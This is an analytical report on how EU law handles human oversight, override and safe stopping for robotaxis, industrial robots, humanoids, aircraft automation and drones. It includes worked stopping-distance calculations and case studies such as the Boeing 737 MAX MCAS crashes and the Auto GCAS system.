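| UN Regulation 157 | The driver can take over at any time, with an exception for inputs that would cause a collision | Emergency braking; a stop if the driver does not respond, normally after at least 10 seconds |
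| Regulation 2022/1426, robotaxis | Passengers and remote staff can request a stop; remote staff can confirm manoeuvres | A stop at the edge of the operational design domain, without waiting for anyone |
| Regulation 2022/1426, valet parking | People can override or deactivate from outside; the effect from inside depends on the manufacturer | Avoidance of all collisions in the car's path; a stop after damage or misuse |
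| UN Regulation 185, with a fallback user | The user takes over once suitably engaged | A stop if the handover fails |
| UN Regulation 185, without a fallback user | The car must not depend on a user to take over | A stop in a safe location |

Regulation 157 comes closest to Article 14. A person with a driving licence can monitor the car, override it and stop it, and the automatic stop protects people if that person fails to act. The regulation also sets a minimum time for the handover, which Article 14 does not.

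A robotaxi only partly matches Article 14. Passengers can interrupt its operation and bring it to a safe state, as paragraph 4(e) requires. But nobody has to watch it continuously, and nobody can correct its steering in time. Passengers also lack the training and authority that Article 26 requires of overseers. Remote staff may have both, but they usually see a car only after it has sent a request for help, so they cannot catch a mistake that its software has not detected. The software failed to detect its mistake in the Cruise crash and in Tempe, where it raised no alarm. For these mistakes, the rules have almost completely replaced human override with automatic fallback.

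The vehicle rules match Article 15 more closely. They require cars to detect faults and reach a safe state, and they require manufacturers to keep checking the cars after sale. Regulation 2022/1426 gives a numerical benchmark for safety. Regulation 185 is vaguer because it uses the standard of a "competent and careful" driver instead of a failure rate, so much will depend on how strictly authorities assess the safety cases.

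Replacing the human is justified when a car has a second or two to avoid a collision, but much harder to justify once the car has stopped. After a crash, a person usually has time to look at the camera images before the car moves again, yet Regulation 2022/1426 lets the car decide alone. The Commission could require human confirmation before a car moves after any collision with a person, or with something the car cannot identify, except where staying still is clearly more dangerous, as on a level crossing. Such collisions are rare, so the requirement would usually take little staff time. The Commission would also have to set a maximum response time and make companies show that they can meet it when much of the fleet requests help at once.

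## Robots and other machinery: stopping, supervision and the transfer of AI duties

EU machinery law relies heavily on stopping, because most robots can safely stop where they are. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It covers robot arms, driverless forklifts and humanoids, but not road vehicles, aircraft or machines built specially for the military. It also excludes household appliances that EU laws on electrical or radio equipment already cover, which probably includes most robot vacuum cleaners.

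Annex III of the regulation contains the safety requirements manufacturers must meet, which already cover control systems, stopping and supervision in some detail.

### Control systems and machines that keep learning

Under section 1.2.1 of Annex III, faults in a control system's hardware or logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations", and neither may foreseeable human errors during operation. This wording is stricter than Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires systems to be as resilient as possible. The difference is smaller in practice because, where the state of the art puts an objective out of reach, the annex requires the manufacturer only to come as close to it as possible. If a robot's neural network overlooks one person in 10,000, its manufacturer needs either a second safeguard, such as an independent laser scanner, or a good explanation of why the state of the art allows nothing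 safer.

Extra rules apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not cause "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". It must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the regulation requires this data to be available for a year. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A warehouse robot may therefore learn a shorter route, but it may not learn to pass closer to people on the grounds that it has had no collisions.

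Finally, the annex requires that "it shall be possible at all times to correct the machinery" so that it stays safe. This is close to human oversight, but the annex does not specify who makes the correction or how quickly, so a software update from the manufacturer a week later might be enough.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Manufacturers often train a network once and freeze it before sale. The word itself suggests that the extra rules do not apply to such a network, because it no longer evolves. A wider reading would include it because its logic came from training and not from a programmer. This reading fits the purpose of the rules better, since a frozen network can overlook a worker as easily as one that keeps learning.

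The answer also affects the robot's status under the AI Act. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of product that a third party must always assess, including self-evolving safety components that use machine learning. If neither this category nor any other on the list covers frozen networks, the AI that detects people in many robots does not meet the AI Act's third-party condition and is not high-risk. The requirements the Commission must write would not apply to it either.

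Manufacturers have complained about this uncertainty. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four industry associations asked the Commission to postpone the provisions on self-evolving safety systems by at least 24 months, partly because it was unclear what the provisions meant. The associations dropped the request in early 2026 without giving a reason. A guide to the regulation might help, but it was unfinished in April 2026 and will not be binding, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

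### Emergency stops, protective stops and stop categories

A person triggers an *emergency stop*, usually with a red button. Section 1.2.4.3 requires it to end the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". Where necessary, it must also start or permit a protective movement, such as opening a pair of rollers that have caught somebody's hand. The button must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must only allow the machine to be restarted, not restart it automatically.

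Under the annex, emergency stop devices are "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them", so a manufacturer cannot rely on the stop button alone.

In ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, a *protective stop* is one that a laser scanner or light curtain triggers, without a human decision, when someone comes too close. The robot keeps its place in the program and can continue once the person has left. Annex III allows this kind of automatic restart if it creates no hazard. A robot in a busy factory may make dozens of protective stops in a shift and go a year without an emergency stop, so the protective stop has to be more dependable than the emergency stop. Manufacturers commonly design it to performance level d.

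IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways of stopping.

| Stop category | What the machine does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once and relies on brakes or friction | It may leave its planned path, coast, or drop its load |
| 1 | Brakes with its motors, then cuts the power | The motors and their controls have to work until it stands still |
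| 2 | Brakes with its motors and keeps the power on | A control fault could set it moving again |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 suits a robot that pauses while a worker places a part in front of it. Annex III calls this an operational stop and requires the machine to monitor and maintain it, so that a monitor can cut the power if the arm starts to drift.

A heavy robot arm with weak brakes can travel further in a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, than in a category 1 stop, which uses the motors to slow the arm before cutting the power. Category 1 is then better unless the motor controls have failed. To cover that failure, designers add a timer that cuts the power if the controlled stop takes too long.

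### How much distance a stop needs

Many robots now work without a fence and slow down or stop as people approach. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes a method for calculating how much space this takes. The gap between person and robot must be at least

person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + allowances.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s, the usual assumption, straight towards a robot that is moving towards them at 1 m/s. The scanner and controls take 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds the person walks 0.64 metres. The robot travels 0.1 metres before it starts braking and, if it slows evenly, 0.15 metres while braking. The gap between them therefore has to be at least 0.89 metres, before allowances.

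The allowances cover measurement errors and parts of the body that the scanner cannot detect. A scanner at ankle height, for example, misses an outstretched arm, which alone can add most of a metre.

If a supervisor has to watch the robot and press a stop button, and this adds one second to the reaction time, the person walks another 1.6 metres and the robot travels another metre, so the required gap grows to about 3.5 metres. One second is optimistic. Drivers in the takeover experiments needed 2.72 seconds on average, and a supervisor who took that long would need a gap of about 8 metres. Pressing a button is easier than taking over a car, but the supervisor may be watching several robots. Few warehouses have room for either gap, so a human supervisor cannot replace a protective stop.

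Slowing the robot down saves little space. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an interview in Beijing Daily (北京日报), describes China's first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027 and suggest a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. If the robot in the example moved at that speed and still took 0.3 seconds to stop, the gap would shrink only from 0.89 to 0.77 metres, because most of it is the distance the person walks. The better reason for the limit is that halving the robot's speed cuts its kinetic energy in a collision to a quarter.

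### When cutting the power is dangerous

Annex III states, in its rules on control systems and again in those on power failure, that no moving part and no "piece held by the machinery" may fall or fly off. A suction gripper holding a box breaks this rule if a category 0 stop shuts off its pump and the box drops. Falling from 1.5 metres, the box would hit somebody's foot at about 5.4 m/s. A valve that preserves the vacuum prevents this, as does a mechanical gripper held shut by springs. However, a gripper that stays closed without power will also keep hold of a trapped hand, so people need a way to open it manually.

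A humanoid robot presents a harder problem, because it stays upright only as long as its motors keep correcting its posture. The Chinese standards require its sensors to update its state at least 200 times a second. An expert who helped to write them told the newspaper that below this rate a humanoid can hardly move, or moves awkwardly. If an emergency stop cuts the power, the robot falls over. A rigid robot 1.7 metres tall that topples like a pole hits the ground head first at

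√(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 m/s,

or 25 km/h. A robot whose joints go limp would crumple and probably land less hard, but it would be more difficult to predict where.

The fall also increases the distance needed between the robot and a person. A gap of 0.9 metres protects a person if the robot stops on the spot, but if it can topple 1.7 metres in any direction, the gap would have to be at least 2.6 metres.

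Section 1.3.1 of Annex III requires machinery to be stable enough to avoid "overturning, falling or uncontrolled movements". On a strict reading, a humanoid that collapses whenever someone presses its stop button does not comply. A category 2 stop keeps the robot on its feet, but the robot continues to balance and may have to take a step if somebody bumps into it, so it is not really at a standstill. A category 1 stop is more promising because the robot could move into a posture that is stable without power before switching its motors off.

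Agility Robotics has built something similar, a humanoid that drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). A kneeling robot has a much shorter distance to fall, but the person keeps walking while it kneels. If the robot in the earlier example needed two seconds to reach a stable posture, without travelling any further than before, the gap would have to be about 3.6 metres, slightly more than the one-second human supervisor needed.

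Kneeling also depends on the joints, the sensors and the balancing software. If somebody presses the button because the balancing software has failed, the robot cannot use that software to get down safely. A humanoid therefore needs fail-operational balance throughout the manoeuvre, for instance from a second computer with its own power reserve, and clear space around it in case that balance fails. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that interest in controls that can cope with hardware failures and falls is growing, but that safety standards lag behind the technology.

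The existing standards leave these robots out. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO, the international standards organisation, explained that ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot that moves around, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and that the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant for industrial robots that balance on legs, wheels or anything else. In mid-2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft, an early stage at which experts can still change it substantially. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to *prEN ISO 25785-1*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. By mid-2026, a separate ISO standard for other industrial mobile robots had not reached the committee stage. Until ISO 25785-1 is finished, a company that sells humanoids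 for factories has to show directly that they meet Annex III. The standard will not help with humanoids for homes or shops because it covers only industrial environments.

### A supervisor with few powers

The Machinery Regulation gives the human overseer of a driverless machine a narrow role. It defines the *supervisory function* as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device for receiving information and giving "limited orders". Where relevant, section 3.2.4 requires this function for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless forklifts. The supervisor may stop the machine, start it, or bring it to a safe position and a safe state, but may not steer it around a pallet or change its task. Remote staff of a robotaxi service have similarly limited powers.

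The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what it is doing, and must raise an alert when a dangerous situation has arisen or is about to arise. If the supervisory function is not active, the machine "shall not be able to operate". A warehouse that loses its network connection may therefore have to stop all its robots.

Section 3.3 requires the control system to "perform the safety functions by itself", even when a supervisor has given an order. If the supervisor sends a forklift to a parking bay and somebody is standing in the way, the forklift must still stop. The aviation standard F3269 lets designers choose whether a human command can bypass the automatic monitor, but machinery law does not allow a remote supervisor's orders to bypass the safety functions.

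Section 3.2.4 allows the supervisor to act only when the supervisor can see the working area, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. Stopping is one of the actions covered, so on a literal reading nobody would be allowed to remotely stop a forklift whose camera had failed. The legislators almost certainly did not intend this. The condition makes sense for starting and moving a machine, but the Commission should clarify in its guide that it does not restrict stopping. A broken scanner is less of a problem, because Annex III requires protective devices to give a stop command when they no longer work fully.

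The rules on emergency stops also have a gap. Under section 3.3.3, none of section 1.2.4, including the duty to fit an emergency stop, applies to the "travelling function" of mobile machines. For a robot without a driver, the regulation relies instead on a protected zone, on sensors that detect people, animals and obstacles, or on both. Driverless warehouse trucks carry stop buttons anyway, and they should, so that a worker who sees a robot pushing a colleague against a shelf can stop it without calling the control room.

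Annex III of the Machinery Regulation is better than Article 14 of the AI Act in one respect, because its ergonomic principles include "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Article 14 calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias but sets no limit on how long they have to watch. Research shows that vigilance declines over time, so a manufacturer whose safety concept needs someone to watch a screen for eight hours is ignoring this principle. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must also communicate its planned actions and the reasons for them to its operators, which would help a supervisor notice a wrong plan before the robot carries it out.

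### Moving the AI duties into machinery law

Annex III already covers faults, stopping and some record-keeping, but it has nothing comparable to the AI Act's requirements on training data, declared accuracy or the overseer's understanding of the system. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Commission must fill these gaps by 2 August 2028 through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council.

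Until the EU has equivalent standards under machinery law, a manufacturer can use the AI Act's harmonised standards. A high-risk AI system that complies with them is presumed to meet Annex III's requirements for such systems. The arrangement is sensible, but manufacturers cannot use it until the AI Act standards exist. The older machinery standards will not fill the gap. Experts have been checking about 670 of them against the new regulation, and the European Commission intends to restrict their legal effect where they do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI.

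*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, notes that manufacturers must still meet the existing safety requirements in full.

#### The forklift example

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the transfer. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, illustrate its objection with a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, but the AI fails to recognise a person and the emergency brake does not engage. The driver brakes just in time. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

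They argue that workers need proof that such systems have passed realistic tests, that investigators can trace failures and that people can oversee the machine. The AI Act would have guaranteed this directly. These protections now depend on rules that nobody has seen, and Ståhl and Romani warn that "standards cannot replace the law" in the meantime. A standard can only explain how to meet an existing requirement.

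They are right about standards, and largely right about the missing record. Annex III requires logs of safety-related decisions, but on the narrow reading only for systems that keep learning, and the forklift's AI might not be one. The annex requires these logs only so that a manufacturer can prove compliance to an authority. It gives the driver and the safety representative no right to see them, and the AI Act does not clearly give them one either.

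Their claim that the AI Act's obligations "no longer apply" to machinery is less accurate, because after the postponement those obligations would not have applied before 2 August 2028 anyway. The transfer removes the certainty about what happens then. The requirements would have begun to apply automatically, but now the Commission has to act first, and the law provides no substitute if it is late.

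#### The legislators' answer

Parliament and the Council defended the transfer in recital 42 of the amending regulation on the grounds that the two laws might overlap, that machinery has a specific nature and that the rules for machines with AI needed simplifying. They also called for protection consistent with the AI Act, and set the 2028 date to "avoid a legal gap". EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine.

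The recital does not explain why the AI Act's own remedies for duplication were inadequate, although Ståhl and Romani raise this point. Recital 37 of the same regulation lists several of these remedies, including provisions that let a company build its AI checks into its existing risk and quality management. The legislators could also have kept machinery in Section A and relied on the Commission's new power to limit duplicate requirements there. The unions have the better argument on whether the transfer was needed.

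The content of sector rules is a stronger argument for them. The AI Act does not specify how much space a robot needs to stop, what a remote supervisor may order or what should happen to a load when the power fails. A delegated act that added the AI Act's requirements on data, testing and oversight to sector rules on these points could protect people working near a forklift better than Article 14 alone.

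The machinery amendment remains politically difficult. KAN, a German occupational safety body, says in its notice *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. Industry viewed the amendment more favourably, according to an assessment published by the Northern Ireland Assembly.

Ståhl and Romani wrote in August 2026 that the Commission had launched a proposal to amend the Machinery Regulation, but no draft of the delegated act appears to have become public by early December. The act will have to reconcile the override required by Article 14 with the few orders a remote supervisor may give under section 3.2.4. The Commission could accept a stop as a sufficient override, which would suit a forklift but not a humanoid carrying a heavy box down stairs. It should also require manufacturers to state how long a supervisor has to respond to an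 alert, and to show in tests that people watching a realistic number of machines can respond in that time.

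## Aircraft and drones: pilot authority and advanced automation

An aircraft, unlike a warehouse robot that can usually stop where it is, has to keep flying until a person or a computer lands it. Pilots have therefore kept authority over automation, at least formally, since the first autopilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation rules, now has to decide how much of that authority AI may have.

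### EASA's levels of AI

Aviation rules only have to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. A recital in the EU's 2026 amendment adds that this must not interfere with the sector's existing approval and enforcement bodies, so EASA keeps its role.

EASA began publishing concept papers in 2021, before the Act existed. They are non-binding guidance on what it expects from AI in aviation. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), EASA was applying the first two papers to individual projects through special conditions. EASA allows companies to use Issue 02 of the paper, from March 2024, to prepare for certification until binding rules are ready.

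In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels by the relationship between the AI and its human user. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Does not interact with it directly | Software that filters sensor data |
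| 1 | Supports a person's perception, analysis or decisions | Makes every decision | A cockpit assistant that compares airports for a diversion |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically | Oversees it and can override it | An airliner that taxis by itself while the crew watches |
| 3 | Operates automatically | Intervenes rarely or never | A delivery drone that nobody steers |

At Level 1, the pilot can ignore the AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options and see what is uncertain, while the pilot makes the decision.

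Level 2 automation needs an override that works in practice. Boeing and EASA have studied a taxiing system that detects obstacles with a laser scanner. The crew monitors it and can disconnect it at any time, as Inside Unmanned Systems reports. An airliner taxiing at 20 knots covers about 10 metres per second, so a crew that takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s² needs about 47 metres to stop. That may be too far if a vehicle suddenly drives into the aircraft's path, but the aircraft is in a safe state once it stops. In the air, the crew has to take over flying as soon as it disconnects the automation.

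### A new dividing line at Level 3

EASA originally divided Level 3 by whether a person could override the system. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* explains that in Level 3A a person supervised the AI and could override it when safety or security required, while in Level 3B nobody could override it. Guillaume Soudain, then EASA's senior software expert, said that even 3B would still have some human oversight, because people would oversee its design. Article 14 of the AI Act requires more than oversight of the design, because people must be able to oversee a system while it is in use.

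Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, is the first to cover Level 3 in detail. In its announcement, EASA (2026) writes that the human user may be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation". EASA accepted comments on the draft until 12 August.

The draft keeps the labels 3A and 3B but changes their meaning, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the draft's opening chapters. In 3A, a person safeguards the system remotely and can step in when it raises an alert. In 3B, no person is involved. Previously, the distinction depended on whether an override was possible.

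This weakens 3A because a supervisor who waits for an alert, like a robotaxi's remote staff, cannot correct a mistake that the system has not detected. EASA should make clear in the final version that the person in 3A can also intervene without an alert and has enough information to know when to.

For flights with no human present, EASA proposes *delegated oversight*, in which an independent "operational oversight system" imitates a watchful person. The blog post reports that EASA designed both this and the remote oversight in Level 3A to satisfy Article 14. It is doubtful that delegated oversight does, because Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons. EASA could instead openly depart from Article 14 for Level 3B and justify the departure with safety evidence.

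The oversight system would work much like a runtime monitor and would need the same independence. But if engineers train a second neural network to judge a flight as a pilot would, instead of verifying a simple rule, that network may share the first one's blind spots.

The draft also encourages the use of AI. EASA could lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes an operation safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This makes sense for a system that prevents more accidents than it causes. But the benefit has to be established by evidence, not by assumptions about how people will use the system, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed.

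### What the proposed rules require

EASA took the first step towards binding rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the NPA as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and AI that learns from data, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Level 3 is therefore still left to the concept paper.

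EASA explained the main requirements to the trade press in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The rules would classify an AI system by how much authority it has and set the evidence required according to the harm it could cause. At first, they would also limit how critical a function AI may perform. A safety-related system could not keep learning in service. Its maker would have to train a new version offline and introduce it through a documented change, and the operator would monitor performance for deviations.

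The system must give operators enough explanation to understand its limits and "safely intervene when necessary". EASA's conference paper goes further, calling for a "clear and workable human role" that includes training, alerts, override and recovery. It warns that placing a human in the loop is not enough, and suggests that authorities question whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations.

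The mention of recovery is an improvement on Article 14, which goes no further than the system halting in a safe state. A pilot who disconnects an AI system in a steep turn has overridden it but still has to level the wings. A test of the override should therefore continue after the pilot presses the button, until the aircraft is flying safely. EASA's descriptions give no figure for how long recovery may take.

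NPA 2025-07 is the first of two proposals. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the task, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend, including those on airworthiness, pilot licences, air traffic control and drones. The second proposal is meant to connect the general specifications to these rules. Without it, no drone rule requires manufacturers to meet the specifications for trustworthy AI.

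EASA planned the second proposal for 2026. Ryan reports that comments on the first closed in March, but that by 10 September the agency had published neither its responses nor the second proposal. Aviation Week described an early timetable with final rules for Levels 1 and 2 by 2026, which is no longer realistic, and for Level 3 by 2028.

Estimates for the aircraft themselves vary even more. In its first roadmap, from 2020, EASA expected fully autonomous large airliners by 2035. In Halldale's article, the head of training at a Spanish flight school says the agency now expects no approvals for Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none for 3B until 2050.

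The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants EASA to move even more slowly. It told Halldale that humans must remain the "sole decision-making authority", and it opposes rules that could give AI even limited operational authority. Level 2 gives AI such authority by letting it act before the pilot has approved anything. EASA has also been preparing to survey passengers on, among other things, whether operators must be able to intervene at any moment, according to money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026).

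Two existing systems move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's approval, and their opposite results are useful evidence on pilot authority. Neither system uses machine learning.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

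Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. If that sensor's reading was too high, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees.

The pilots had two ways to override MCAS. They could move the stabiliser back with switches on the control column, but MCAS started again five seconds after they let go if the sensor still showed a high angle. They could also cut the electric power to the stabiliser with two other switches, but then had to adjust it by turning a wheel by hand.

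Boeing assumed in certification that pilots would respond to MCAS within four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would have moved it about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and completed its full movement within ten.

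This assumption affected the design as well as the manual. Because Boeing expected pilots to correct the problem quickly, it rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". A major failure may occur up to once per 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one once per billion. More importantly, certification rules do not let a single fault cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have prevented Boeing from relying on one sensor. In effect, Boeing relied on pilots to override the system instead of adding a second sensor.

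The Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong. They also criticised the reliance on a single sensor, the omission of MCAS from the pilots' manuals, and the miscalibrated replacement sensor on the accident aircraft.

The NTSB, which assisted both investigations, explained in 2019 why the four seconds had been misleading. Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to an unwanted stabiliser movement on its own, but on the accident flights the faulty sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off airspeed and altitude alerts. The crews had to work out which of these warnings pointed to the real problem while the aircraft kept pushing its nose down.

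The Indonesian captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, who countered it less effectively. Neither used the cut-out switches. A different crew, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, had used them on the same aircraft's previous flight and landed safely.

The Ethiopian crew did cut power to the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They apparently switched the power back on to use the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered using existing procedures, and that the final report should have examined the crew's performance more closely.

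Both positions can be right. A well-prepared crew could have saved the aircraft, but a manufacturer should not build a system that needs such a crew every time a sensor fails. If Article 14 had applied, Boeing could have pointed to an override and something like a stop button, but it would have had much more trouble showing that pilots could understand the system, because they had never heard of it.

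Boeing's revised MCAS compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. Regulators also required new training. When EASA cleared the aircraft to return to service in January 2021, it explicitly allowed crews to stop the stick shaker if it falsely warned of a stall, so that it would not distract them. Most of these changes limit how far the system can counteract the pilots, rather than relying on pilots to react faster.

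### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

An automatic system can also save a pilot who is unable to react. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a tight turn because the acceleration drains blood from the brain, or become so absorbed in a task that they do not notice they are flying toward the ground.

The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters since 2014. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick.

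In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a steep dive at full power. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, but he did not respond. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive at about 1,200 km/h, and he regained consciousness during the recovery.

By the early 2020s, the system's developers credited it with saving more than ten pilots. That count may include pilots who might have pulled up half a second later without help, though in the Arizona case it is hard to see what else could have saved the student. The system depends on its map and on knowing its own position, so its record in fighters is weak evidence of how well it would avoid a new radio mast or another aircraft.

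The system's designers put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and avoiding collisions third. The system therefore waits to intervene until almost the last moment, when an alert pilot would already have pulled up. This avoids the false alarms that would lead pilots to switch it off.

The Auto GCAS override works well because it requires little of the pilot. An unconscious pilot needs to do nothing, and a conscious pilot who knows the recovery is unnecessary can cancel it with one finger. With MCAS, pilots who were already overloaded had to diagnose the problem, and the system kept reactivating after they countered it. The important difference is that a pilot who does nothing is usually safe with Auto GCAS, whereas doing nothing led to a crash when MCAS was acting on false data.

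The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so Auto GCAS is an example of good design but not a guide to compliance. Garmin's Autoland, which the US regulator first approved in 2020, applies the same principle in civil aircraft. It can land a small aircraft when a passenger presses a button or the pilot stops responding, and a pilot who recovers can switch it off.

These systems are a good argument against the strictest form of the European Cockpit Association's position. A rule that a human must make every decision would forbid them from rescuing an incapacitated pilot. The association has a stronger objection to AI that nobody can understand, because Auto GCAS follows rules that engineers can check, and a neural network with the same authority would need separate evidence.

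### Drones that lose their control link

A drone pilot normally commands the aircraft by radio. The link can fail because the drone flies behind a hill, a transmitter breaks or somebody jams the signal. Without the link, the drone can only follow instructions it already has.

Short signal interruptions are common, so a drone usually waits a few seconds before it reacts. At 15 metres per second, it flies 45 metres during a three-second wait. It may then hover in case the signal returns, or climb to a preset height and fly back to its starting point.

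A return flight can go wrong if the operator planned it badly. If the preset height is 60 metres and there is an 80-metre crane on the direct route, the drone may fly into it. The operator also has to allow for wind. A drone 3 kilometres away that flies at 15 m/s needs just over three minutes to return in still air, but just over seven against a headwind of 8 m/s. If its battery will last only five minutes, it needs to land somewhere else, at a place the operator should have chosen before take-off.

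The last resort is *flight termination*, which deliberately ends the flight, for example by stopping the motors. Without air resistance, a drone that stops its motors at a height of 120 metres while flying at 15 m/s falls for about five seconds, lands 74 metres further on and hits the ground at about 50 m/s. A parachute that slows the descent to 5 m/s makes the impact far less dangerous, but a wind of 8 m/s then carries the drone 192 metres during the 24-second descent. EASA's usual starting point is to make the empty zone around a flight as wide as the drone's height, here 120 metres, which would be enough for the drone without a parachute but not for the one with it.

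EU drone rules already provide for loss of the control link. Regulation (EU) 2019/947, on drone operations, requires remote pilots to be able to keep control of the aircraft except when the link is lost. Regulation (EU) 2019/945, on the drones themselves, requires most of the heavier consumer classes to have a reliable and predictable way to recover the link or end the flight with less danger to others. Classes C5 and C6, which are meant for riskier flights, must also give the pilot a way to end the flight that is independent of the automatic flight controls.

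That independence protects against a software crash, but a jammer may still block both radios and stop the command from arriving.

The law defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. EASA's guidance excludes phases when a lost link or an emergency procedure prevents the pilot from intervening. A drone that flies itself home for seven minutes after losing its link is therefore not legally autonomous. This exclusion is sensible for licensing, because without it nearly every drone would sometimes count as autonomous. However, the drone still has to avoid obstacles and other aircraft without help during those minutes.

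AI may increasingly do that work. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists avoiding collisions and detecting obstacles on a delivery pad among the uses of AI for drones. AI used for either task could be a safety component, since a mistake could injure someone. Whether it is also high-risk under the AI Act depends partly on whether a third party must assess the drone.

For medium-risk flights, EASA's *AMC & GM to Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2023) lets national authorities require EASA to verify a drone's design even when the safety objectives call for less than the highest level of assurance. Two authorities could therefore treat the same drone differently. It is unclear whether a drone meets the AI Act's condition that the product is *required* to undergo an assessment if an authority *may* require one but does not have to.

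### Override when the command cannot arrive

When the link is down, a remote pilot cannot replace, cancel or reverse anything, so there is no override in the ordinary sense. The pilot's last effective decision is the plan the drone received before it lost contact. The quality of this advance oversight depends on the plan, so an operator who leaves the drone on its factory "return home" setting without checking the route has exercised very little oversight.

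Engineers can program a drone to start an agreed fallback when it stops receiving a regular signal from the ground station. Machinery law similarly forbids a driverless forklift to operate without its supervisory function. But the forklift can stop, while the drone has to select one of several actions that each carry some risk. A jammer can also force a drone to turn back or land by blocking the signal.

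A drone that loses its control link may also be unable to fly home, because it needs to know its position and jamming can block satellite navigation along with the control signal. An operator who tests the two failures only separately will miss this common cause. The drone needs a response that works without either signal, such as a slow vertical descent guided by a camera or, over empty ground, flight termination.

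Software can also prevent the fallback from starting. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link during a test in Maryland. It should have returned to base, but a software fault prevented this, and it flew about 37 kilometres, into restricted airspace near Washington. Operators regained control from another ground station about half an hour later. A delivery drone could have the same fault. An independent monitor that detects when the drone leaves its planned route could end the flight even if the main software does not recognise the lost link.

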